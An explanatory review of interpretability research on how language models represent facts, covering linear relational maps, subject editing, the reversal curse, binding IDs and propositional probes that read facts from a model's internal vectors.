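Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the score for occupations and gender is less impressive than it seems. The scores for capital cities and comparatives are much harder to explain by chance.

Simpler maps did worse in every category of relation, and the comparisons show what each part of the method contributes:

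- Decoding *s* directly, as if it were already the output, tests whether the answer is simply the next word the vector points to.
- Adding a constant offset to *s* without multiplying by a matrix tests whether a relation is only a shift in one direction, as in the word arithmetic that Merullo and colleagues studied.
- Fitting a matrix by linear regression on the same eight examples tests whether the derivatives help. Eight examples are very few for fitting a matrix with millions of entries, so this comparison doesn't show that regression would fail with more data.
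- Applying the Jacobian method to the name's initial embedding, before any layer has processed it, tests whether the early layers matter.

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of companies, but none of the maps for this relation matched its answers more than 6% of the time, regardless of the layer or the eight examples used. The worst results came from relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many such names for one layer to encode linearly. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because superlatives of adjectives had 79 different answers and a faithfulness of 93%, while the evolved forms of Pokémon had 44 answers and a faithfulness of only 15%. Rohweder and colleagues propose instead that a relation is linear when the subject alone readily evokes the answer.

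### Later tests

Other models show a pattern similar to GPT-J's. Hernandez and colleagues found that relations rank similarly in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71 with GPT-J. In the much newer OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for capital cities, 7.5% for fathers and 5% for CEOs. They chose the layer and β on the same subjects they used for these scores, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

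They also found that some high faithfulness scores mean little. The test compares only the first token of each answer, and OLMo answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university the dataset lists. A map that always returned "University" would match the model in all 54 cases. For presidents' years of birth and election, faithfulness was 100% only because the first token of each answer was a space. When the space was moved into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74% and 79%.

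A low score doesn't prove that a relation is nonlinear, either. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that the Jacobian method missed some linear relations that a trained probe detected in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated each relation's matrix by regression on three quarters of its examples, instead of from the Jacobian. They judged the maps by how closely their predicted vectors matched the correct objects' vectors, rather than by agreement with the model's answers. Across 28 relations and four models, this measure correlated strongly with faithfulness (0.86 to 0.90), so the contrast between relations doesn't depend on one way of estimating the matrix.

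A linear map produces an answer for any vector, whether or not the model has learned anything about the subject. Paccanaro and Hinton noted that their own system always picked an answer unless they added a threshold for "don't know". To test whether language models have a similar problem, Lu and colleagues invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a landmark called Tedoso Hall, and asked four models about them. The more linear the relation, the more often a model made up an answer instead of declining to answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This fits the idea that the model applies a general map to unknown names, although a correlation across relations can't establish it.

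### Editing a subject through the inverse map

A map could predict the model's answers without capturing what the model does with *s*. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used it in reverse. If *W* describes how changes in *s* affect the output, then its inverse should show how to change *s* to get a different output *o*′:

Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

In the invented example, turning Miles Davis into a guitarist means changing the output from (7, 2) to Cat Stevens's (5, 8), a difference of (−2, 6). The inverse of *W* turns this difference into Δ*s* = (3, −2), because *W* times (3, −2) is (−2, 6). Adding Δ*s* to the original vector (1, 3) gives (4, 1), which the experimenter patches in at the last token of "Miles Davis". The edit succeeds if the model's top answer is now "guitar".

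The formula for the prediction implies dividing Δ*s* by β, but in practice Hernandez and colleagues left β out because larger edits worked better. They also inverted only the part of *W* with the strongest effect on the output, because the full inverse would greatly amplify the directions in which *W* has almost no effect, and these contain mostly noise. For capital cities, keeping 68 directions was enough.

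The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average across relations. After one edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". After another, it continued "Siri was created by" with Google and went on to mention Google Maps.

To get an upper limit for comparison, Hernandez and colleagues replaced *s* with the real vector of a subject that has the desired answer, such as Cat Stevens. For the relations they compared layer by layer, the calculated edit worked about as well as this replacement. They also tried inserting the output vector *o*′ or the vector that the model uses to score the word "guitar". Those insertions behaved differently from the calculated edit, so the edit did more than write the answer into the subject's position. Both the calculated edit and the real replacement became less effective in deeper layers, probably because information about the original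 subject had already reached other tokens.

Edits succeeded more often than predictions for almost every relation, including some with low faithfulness. When the relation was the country a city is in, 89% of edits worked, but the map predicted only 44% of the answers. One likely reason is that an edit only has to push the vector far enough in a suitable direction for the model's own layers to compute the answer, whereas a prediction has to replace those layers. Edits also had an advantage because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions that maximised edit success. High edit success is therefore good evidence that *W* captures directions the model uses, but weaker evidence that the whole computation is linear.

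### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also use these maps to inspect a model. Their method, the attribute lens, applies a relation's map to the vector at any token and layer, then decodes the result into words. Bill Bradley, a former senator, played professional basketball and studied at Princeton. On the text "Bill Bradley was a", the maps for sports and universities extract different facts from the same vectors.

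They used the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J state a falsehood. One kind of prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. At the last mention of the subject, the lens ranked the true answer first for 54% of the prompts and in the top three for 71%. When prompts stated the falsehood once and then asked for an exact repetition, the model gave the true answer 3% of the time, and the lens ranked it first 63% of the time. The lens can therefore read the correct capital at "England" even when the model answers "Oslo".

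### What is not linear

The matrix *W* summarises how the later layers respond to one kind of subject in one kind of prompt, and is not stored anywhere in the model. If the prompt asks where Miles Davis was born instead of what he plays, *F* changes, and *W* changes with it. The step from subject to object is linear once the prompt has fixed the relation.

It also starts only after the model has processed the subject's name. The initial embeddings of the name's tokens contain little information about the subject, and Jacobian maps applied to them did poorly. The early feed-forward layers, which are nonlinear, add most of that information, a process Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment. They measured it by decoding the 50 most likely words from a subject's vector and calculating the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, leaving out common words. For the average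 of the initial embeddings, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. At the last token of the name, it rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the decoded words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

Trained probes show a similar increase in newer models. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) fitted an affine map for each relation in five models and scored it against the correct answer rather than the model's own answer. The score is 1 when the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. For facts about people, it averaged 0.44 on the initial embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, usually between half and four fifths of the way through the model. So some facts are linearly readable from the initial embeddings, and the layers up to the best one make many more readable.

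A subject's vectors can contain all the information needed for one particular answer much earlier. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) copied a subject's vectors from one layer into all later layers, which stops any further processing of the name. The earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

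Getting to that point usually takes several layers, but not necessarily adjacent ones. Qwen could skip at least one layer on the way for 79% of the facts. In over 80% of cases in both models, Hochman and colleagues also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could produce the same answer. The model therefore has no single place where it looks up a fact about a subject. The finished vector was also not always enough on its own. When Hochman and colleagues gave LLaMA's later layers the finished vectors but replaced everything earlier at the name with vectors for a different subject, the model failed on 44.5% of the facts. For those facts, the end of the prompt needs information that attention has already taken from the name at earlier layers, which a map from one vector at one layer leaves out.

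The range of layers where a linear map works can also end before the last layer. In GPT-J, the maps from athletes to their sports worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness fell sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the late layers at the athlete's name switch from collecting facts about the person to predicting the next word, which is "plays" in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of". They tested this by removing the words for the relation, so that the sport followed the name directly, and the late drop disappeared.

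Models may differ in which components enrich the subject representation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found the strongest causal effects in the early feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, but in the early attention layers of Qwen-based models.

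## Whether the linear maps encode relations or properties

A linear map that turns the vector for Thailand into an output meaning "Bangkok" may encode the relation "capital of", or it may only read out a property of Thailand. By the middle layers, the vector for Thailand may already contain Bangkok, along with the Thai language, the baht and much else. The map may then only extract the information about cities, without encoding a relation.

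If each matrix encodes a relation, it should fail on other relations, even those with the same kind of answer, and whether a map works should depend mainly on the relation. If the matrices instead read properties, relations with the same kind of answer should be able to share a matrix, and a map should work whenever the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector.

### Trying each map on other relations

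Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, used one small network to replace the matrices for all 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues collected. The network shrinks the subject's vector to 50 numbers and a vector for the relation to eight, combines the two through a three-dimensional table of numbers to get 50 numbers for the object, and expands those to a full-size vector. With these sizes, it has about 462,000 parameters, compared with about 788 million entries in the 47 matrices for GPT-J.

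Networks with fewer than a million parameters reproduced the facts better than 47 maps from the Jacobian method, which got 41% right on average. Christ and colleagues call this score faithfulness too, but they compare a map's output with the correct answer, not with the model's own. The small networks had an advantage because they trained on the facts in question, while each Jacobian map came from eight examples. On new subjects, the compressed maps did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer in only 34 of the 47 relations. Compression is also weak evidence for shared properties, because the relations compressed well even though most of them have little to do with each other.

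A more direct test applied every relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but some reached over 70% on a different one. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic could be swapped for one another, scoring around 65%, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives start with the same token as the plain adjective.

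Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations, chosen to overlap, and found that the maps formed blocks. Maps whose answers were countries worked on each other's subjects, whether these were landmarks or languages, and so did the maps for noun and adjective antonyms. Accuracy was zero between blocks with no property in common. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar blocks. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of", rather than specific relations. However, the blocks don't always match the concepts a person would choose. The gender relations split into one block for roles such as occupations and another for people's names, and the age relations did not form a block.

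On new subjects, the small network for the 79 relations got 42% right, while guessing the most common answer got 30%. The network did better than this baseline on 49 relations, the same on eight and worse on 22. For a relation missing from its training data, it succeeded only when a training relation was so similar that the two relations' maps were interchangeable.

Arithmetic was an exception. Christ and colleagues trained the network on most of 50 relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", and tested it on the rest, where it got 96% right. A fixed property of the number 13 can't explain this, because the answer has to be 19 for "plus 6" and 10 for "minus 3". The network must have learned how the map changes with the operation. When they gave it random vectors for the relations, it could still memorise the training examples but did far worse on new ones.

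The country block has a second explanation. Cities and landmarks are both located in countries, so a map that works for both might encode a general relation of location. To distinguish the two explanations, we need relations that apply to the same subjects and have the same kind of answer, but give different answers. For example, Australia's capital is not its largest city.

### Exchanging the matrices of two relations

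Rohweder and colleagues tested this pair in OLMo-3-7B. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which the model knows both cities. They then combined the offset for one relation with the matrix for the other. The offset is the part of the map that is the same for every subject. They did the same with the sport and the playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows how many answers were right.

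| Offset for | Subjects | With its own matrix | With the other relation's matrix | With no matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position of an athlete | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport of an athlete | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The offset for capitals still produced 12 capitals when combined with the matrix from the relation "largest city". So the offset, rather than the matrix, mostly determines which of the two relations the map computes. The offset can't be storing the answers, since it got none of the cities right on its own. The matrix may raise the scores of both Canberra and Sydney, with the offset then favouring whatever capitals have in common.

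The matrices are not fully interchangeable. When the matrix came from a prompt about currencies, the same offsets produced the capital in only six cases and the largest city in only five. The property account predicts roughly this result, since it assigns one matrix to a country's cities and another to its money.

The numbers are small, however, and even the unmodified maps missed 10 of the 22 countries. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the scaling factor β on an earlier version of the experiment that used the same athletes and some of the same countries. The father and mother relations would make the best test, since both answers are personal names, but their maps almost never work.

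### Predicting linearity without the relation

In their main experiment, Rohweder and colleagues left the relation out altogether. They placed each subject in the neutral prompt "… is known for" and computed the Jacobian for several reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries. From these they built what they call an entity lens:

lens(*s*) = average of *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)

Here *s* is the subject's vector and *s*ᵢ is the vector of a reference subject. Decoding the result ranks all words by how strongly the model associates them with this subject compared with the reference subjects. For Russia, one would expect "vodka" or "Kremlin" to rank high. Rohweder and colleagues then checked how high the model's answer to each relation's question appeared in this ranking. The lens uses neither the wording of the relation nor any of its facts.

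Across 28 relations, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the ordinary maps. We would expect little correlation if linearity belonged to the relation.

The correlation rose slightly, to 0.78, after statistical controls for the number of possible answers and word frequency. Either could have been a simpler explanation for the correlation, because few possible answers or frequent words might make a relation easy for both methods. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject, such as people, was left out.

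The maps for the gender of a name, a person's university and the continent of a landmark do better than the lens predicts. They only have to choose among a few likely answers, so they can succeed even if the answer isn't prominent for any particular subject. The maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs, which have hundreds of possible answers and a different one for nearly every subject, do worse than the lens predicts.

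The correlation also depends on details of the method. Rohweder and colleagues tuned the maps on the subjects they scored, so it might differ on fresh data. It was 0.42 before they corrected the scores for presidents' years. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models, and from 0.24 to 0.73 in Qwen3 8B depending on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, a still simpler method, decoding the subject's vector as if it were already the output, predicted faithfulness better (0.79) than the lens did. That method doesn't use the relation either, so its result supports the same conclusion about where linearity comes from.

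To check what the lens measures, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the answer came up. A city's country appeared in 96% of cases and a person's father in 11%. Across 14 relations, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens ranked the answer among its top five words.

Within a single relation, however, the lens only weakly predicts which facts the map gets right (a median correlation of 0.24). Ambiguous names are one reason. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better.

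Rohweder and colleagues also used a version of the lens in place of the matrix in the exchange experiment. With the offset for sports, it got 21 athletes right, compared with 22 for the proper matrix. With the offset for capitals, it got seven right, compared with 12. A subject's general associations are therefore nearly enough for some relations, while for others the prompt also affects what the model extracts from the subject.

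### Frequency in the training data

An answer may become prominent in a subject's vector because the two names often occur together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted such co-occurrences in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. For each relation, they measured how often an edit through the inverse map changed the model's answer as intended. Edit success correlated more strongly with the average co-occurrence of subject and object (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

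Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the typical pair had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J or 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose development Merullo and colleagues could follow, it didn't matter whether the pairs reached this count early or late in training.

These counts don't distinguish between relations. A text that mentions France and Paris counts whether it is about government or football. This fits the property account, because such texts would make Paris prominent in the vector for France whatever the question. But frequency is probably only part of the explanation. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. The frequency of the object alone correlated more strongly with faithfulness, at 0.57.

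A model can also know facts that no single linear map captures. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, although a star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. But edits through the linear map for this relation worked only 44% of the time.

### When linearity has to hold

Two models can give every possible next token the same probability and still have different internal vectors. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that, under certain conditions, if linearity holds in one such model, it holds in every model with the same next-token probabilities.

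Let *f*(*s*) be the final-layer vector after a text *s*, and *f*(*s*, *q*) the vector after the same text followed by a question *q*. They call the question linear if a matrix *A* and an offset *a* exist such that, for every text *s*,

*f*(*s*, *q*) = *A f*(*s*) + *a*

The equation has to hold only in the directions that matter for the possible answers. According to the theorem, if those directions and the directions of *f*(*s*) that *A* depends on all affect the model's next-token probabilities, then every model with the same probabilities also has such a linear map. The theorem requires this condition because directions that don't affect the probabilities can differ arbitrarily between models.

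When the condition holds, linearity depends on what a model predicts, not on how it arranges its vectors. The theorem doesn't directly cover the maps for capitals or sports, because those start from a middle layer. Separately trained models also never have exactly the same probabilities.

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* tests a version of this definition on whole sentences. From the vector of a sentence without any question, a probe predicted the probabilities the model would give to answers such as "past", "present" and "future" when asked about the tense. The probe's F1 score, which is 1 when its top answers match the model's perfectly, was about 0.9 or higher for tense and truth in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For the language of a sentence, it was 0.98 in Llama but only 0.62 in Gemma. Language and tense were readable from the early layers, while truth was most readable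 in the middle ones.

A high score doesn't mean the model's answers are correct. Llama did no better than a simple baseline at telling opinions from facts, yet the probe predicted its answers fairly well (0.88). Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every sentence on that task, and a linear map can reproduce such answers without using any information from the vector.

The wording of the question also mattered. Asking in Italian about the language of a sentence lowered Llama's score by 6.7 points, and asking in Italian or Spanish lowered Gemma's by 12.5 on average. Changing the answers from "true" and "false" to "yes" and "no" or "valid" and "invalid" barely affected Llama but affected Gemma considerably, especially in the early layers. Since the sentences stayed the same, linearity must depend on how the model responds to the question as well as on what the sentences' vectors contain.

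### Subjects that contain their own answers

For the property account to work, a subject's vector must have room for the answers to many different questions. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much room this takes. In their setting there are *N* subjects and *R* relations, and each relation pairs the subjects at random with *N* attributes. They proved that a transformer with one layer can answer every question correctly if its vectors have

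*d* = 6*R* log *N* + 1

entries. The dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects because distinct codes can be short. Twelve binary digits are enough to give 4,096 attributes different codes, and a few times as many keep the codes nearly at right angles.

In the proof, a subject's vector consists of *R* blocks, one for each relation. The vector for France would have the code for Paris in its first block, the code for French in the second and the code for the euro in the third. This makes it a sum of attribute vectors, each in its own block. The feed-forward layer keeps the block for the relation named in the prompt and sets the others to zero. It could do this by subtracting a large number from the unwanted blocks and then replacing negative values with zero.

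Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on such random facts to see whether ordinary training finds a similar solution. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the models needed 128 dimensions to memorise every fact, or 512 if the subjects' vectors stayed fixed at their random starting values. The dimension needed with trained vectors grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theorem predicts. After training, a separate linear map for each relation could recover nearly every attribute from a subject's vector.

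In the most informative test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the feed-forward layer and invented a completely new set of facts. They used the linear maps to calculate the vector each subject would need to contain its new attributes, and inserted those vectors. The frozen layer produced correct answers to many of the new questions without further training. It couldn't have stored facts that didn't exist when it was trained, so it must have learned to select an attribute by relation. In the models with random subject vectors, the same procedure gave results near chance.

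Errors in models with too few dimensions are also consistent with this account. With 48 dimensions, the model was 59% accurate, and 84% of its errors were attributes of the right subject but for a different relation. If the errors were random, 0.37% would be of this kind. In a model with random subject vectors and similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

In these small models, the relation selects Bangkok from what the vector for Thailand contains, rather than transforming Thailand into Bangkok. It is less certain that large language models work this way, because Ravfogel and colleagues tested them only with probes. On T-REx, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the correct answer first in 53% to 55% of cases in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. For each model, the test included only facts it could recall.

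### The converse of a relation

A model that represented the relation "capital of" itself should be able to use it in both directions, from Thailand to Bangkok and from Bangkok to Thailand. If facts are instead attributes inside the subject's vector, learning to put Bangkok into the vector for Thailand does not help the model put Thailand into the vector for Bangkok.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found such an asymmetry in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When a question gave the description, such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model scored 50.0% in the same direction and 0.0%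 in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Rewording the sentences, using larger models and adding other facts in both orders didn't help.

GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given a parent it had named correctly, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem is specific to facts stored in the weights.

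The way these models are trained explains much of this. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, the sentence "A is B" trains a left-to-right model to produce B after A, but not A after B. Other training methods can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversed task for GLM, which learns by filling in gaps, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows that even a one-layer left-to-right transformer can learn to reverse facts if the training data includes suitable extra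 examples.

The gap is much smaller in later commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5's recall was 82.9% for direct questions and 74% for reversed ones. Reasoning before answering narrows such gaps. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested. The paper takes this as evidence that the models have the association in both directions and only struggle to recall it. But a multiple-choice question lists the candidates, so a model could also answer by checking each one in the forward direction.

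Answering in both directions doesn't require a single representation of the relation either. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models whose training overcame the reversal curse. The models succeeded only if training explicitly required them to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Probes and distances between vectors suggested that the models stored the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries.

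*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes models that seem to have learned something closer to a relation. It tests models trained on family relations for a bilinear structure, a matrix *M* that scores a subject and an object together as *s*ᵀ*Mo*. The same matrix works in both directions, because *s*ᵀ*Mo* = *o*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*s*. Bilinear probes were accurate for every relation in models that could reverse facts, and their accuracy was close to zero in models that couldn't. A transformer can therefore learn a relation that works both ways, but a linear map from subject to object is not evidence that it has. Most of these maps show only that the subject's vector contains the answer and that the wording of the prompt selects it.

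## Binding in context: the tag shared by an entity and its attribute

The vector for Thailand can contain information about Bangkok because the two names often occur together in the training data. Training doesn't supply the pairing of Thailand with Bob, so the model has to record it while processing the text. It can't do this at "Bob", because the country comes later. It could do it at "Thailand" in at least two ways, by copying Bob's identity into the vector for Thailand or by marking both words with the same tag.

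Feng and Steinhardt proposed the second option, which they call the binding ID mechanism. The tag depends on which pair the words belong to, but not on the words themselves. The *k*-th entity *e* has the vector *f*ᴇ(*e*) + *b*ᴇ(*k*) and its attribute *a* has the vector *f*ᴀ(*a*) + *b*ᴀ(*k*), where *f* encodes the word and *b* is the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the same *k* as Bob. The hypothesis makes the strong claim that nothing else in these two vectors affects the answer.

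### Two predictions

In the second text, Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dan in the capital of Egypt. The vector at "Italy" is *f*ᴀ(Italy) + *b*ᴀ(1), and the vector at "France" in the first text is *f*ᴀ(France) + *b*ᴀ(1). Patching the Italy vector over the France vector therefore changes the country but not the tag. The model should answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. If the vector at "Italy" contained Carol's identity instead of a tag, the patched vector would not match Alice. Feng and Steinhardt call the predicted behaviour factorizability.

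They tested it in LLaMA-30B by replacing the vectors of a name, a country or both at all layers, while keeping the vectors at later words fixed. They then asked about all four people, and the results matched the prediction. When they replaced only the first country, the model answered the question about the first person with the new country's capital. When they replaced the first name as well, the model gave that capital for the new person. For the original person, whose vector was gone, it assigned roughly equal probabilities to all the candidates. They also had to replace the vectors of the token right after each name, because that token carries binding information too.

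The second prediction is position independence. If the model matches tags, the position of a tagged vector in the text shouldn't matter. LLaMA models apply a token's position inside each attention head, by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on position, rather than storing it in the residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt could therefore change a vector's apparent position without changing its contents. They moved the vectors for the two names one step at a time until they had changed places. The answers hardly changed, though they should have swapped if the model paired names with countries by position.

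Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later in the text, regardless of whom the question was about. Pairing by position would have produced a different effect. Feng and Steinhardt attribute the increase to the rotation, which tends to weaken attention to distant tokens. In later tests they corrected for it by subtracting each answer's median log-probability over all the questions.

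### Swapping the tags

The tests so far moved or replaced whole vectors. To edit only the tag, one has to separate it from the word, which is possible by averaging. Take 500 texts with different names and countries. The average vector at the second country minus the average vector at the first is

Δᴀ = *b*ᴀ(2) − *b*ᴀ(1)

because the contributions of the countries themselves average out to the same thing in both places. Adding Δᴀ to the vector at "France" turns it into *f*ᴀ(France) + *b*ᴀ(2), and subtracting Δᴀ from the vector at "Thailand" turns that into *f*ᴀ(Thailand) + *b*ᴀ(1). France now has Bob's tag and Thailand has Alice's, so the model should give each person the other's city. Swapping the tags of the names, with a difference Δᴇ calculated in the same way, should have the same effect. Swapping both should restore the original pairing. The table shows how often the model still gave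 the original answers.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Tags of the countries swapped | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Tags of the names swapped | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both swapped | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The measure compares only the cities in the text, so an accuracy of 0.00 means that the model ranked the wrong person's city first every time. The random vectors were as long as the real differences, which rules out that any edit of this size would cause these errors. The recovery after a double swap is the most convincing result, because it is hard to explain unless the model compares the two tags.

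The edited pairing also affects further reasoning. A harder task added statements such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and then asked for the favourite colour of someone whose country the text had given. LLaMA-65B answered correctly 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Swapping either set of tags lowered accuracy to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both sets brought it back to 71% and 77%.

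Swaps also worked almost perfectly in three-term statements, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". But each test kept one term the same in both statements, for example by making both people Italian, so the tags only had to distinguish two pairs.

### Geometry, transfer and scale

Feng and Steinhardt tested which vectors can serve as tags. In LLaMA-13B, giving both pairs the same tag reduced accuracy to chance. They then tried new tags, made by combining the differences between the first, second and third tags in various proportions. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new tags were close together, but the model answered correctly when they were far apart, even if the combinations lay well outside the area between the real tags. The tags are therefore points in a continuous space rather than a fixed list of symbols, and the model does not reliably distinguish nearby points.

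The tags are also partly interchangeable between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences calculated from other kinds of text.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy on the capitals task |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| All names first, then all countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
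| Coloured shapes | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |
| No tags | 0.30 |

When the tags come from the same task, the removal and the addition cancel out, so 0.88 is the reference point for the other scores. Tags from sentences about coloured shapes (the colour is the entity and the shape is the attribute) recover much of the loss. The low score for biographies is unsurprising, because each biography is about a sentence long and the method assumes that an attribute occupies a single token.

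Swapping tags worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models, and Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested. Models may not need to be large, though, since Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found binding IDs in small networks trained from scratch on varied data.

### A task without tags

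Models sometimes choose the first option, copying one item's identity into the vector of the other. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding and found it in a multiple-choice task, where the model (Tulu-13B) had to classify a film review. The options came before the review:

C: Negative
A: Positive

In a second prompt, "Negative" had the letter A and "Positive" had the letter C. Feng and Steinhardt copied vectors from the second prompt into the first, starting from the end of each line. Copying only the vectors at "ative" (the last part of "Negative") and at the space after it changed the model's choice of letters almost completely.

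Tags can't explain this. "Negative" is the first option in both prompts, so its vector should contain the same word and tag in both, and copying it should change nothing. The vector must contain the letter itself. Feng and Steinhardt don't establish why the model uses direct binding here. One possible reason is that the letter comes just before the option, so the model can copy it forward right away. But the names in the capitals task also come before their countries, so order alone doesn't explain the difference.

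### Reading whole facts from the vectors

If bound words have matching tags, an observer should be able to match them too, and read facts such as lives(Alice, France) from a model's vectors without querying the model. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a tool for this.

The main difficulty is that *b*ᴇ(*k*) and *b*ᴀ(*k*) are different vectors, and averaging reveals only the differences between tags, not how a name's tag relates to a country's. Feng and colleagues recovered this relationship from the model's behaviour:

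1. They took texts about two people and moved both pairs' tags to the midpoint between them. The model could then only guess, so the average probability of the right country was 0.5.
2. They added a small vector *x* to one name and subtracted it from the other, and did the same with a vector *y* for the countries.
3. They measured how the probability of the right answer, *F*(*x*, *y*), responded. It should rise only if *x* and *y* match in the way that a name's tag matches a country's.

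If *F* depends on *x* and *y* through a product *x*ᵀ*Hy*, the matrix *H* is the mixed second derivative of *F*, up to a scaling factor. Its strongest directions make up the binding subspace. In Tulu-2-13B, 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough: swapping only that part of two names' vectors swapped the countries the model assigned to them. Swapping random subspaces of any size never did this without also swapping the names. Feng and colleagues derived the binding subspace from texts about two people, but it also worked for a third. A subspace found by training directly on swaps between two people failed to swap the second person's tag with the third's.

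The complete tool, called propositional probes, first uses ordinary linear probes to identify which tokens stand for a name, a country, a food or an occupation. It then matches each country, food and occupation to the name with the most similar vector in the binding subspace.

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes on simple template sentences about two people, with three facts for each. They then tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about every fact. The score is the number of facts that the output shares with the truth, divided by the number of facts in either.

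| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories after the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

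When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the score on the templates fell to 0.33, about the score expected from finding the right words but assigning them to the two people at random. The average score also obscures how often the probes made at least one mistake in a story. They got all six facts right in only 55% of the stories, compared with 93% when the model answered questions.

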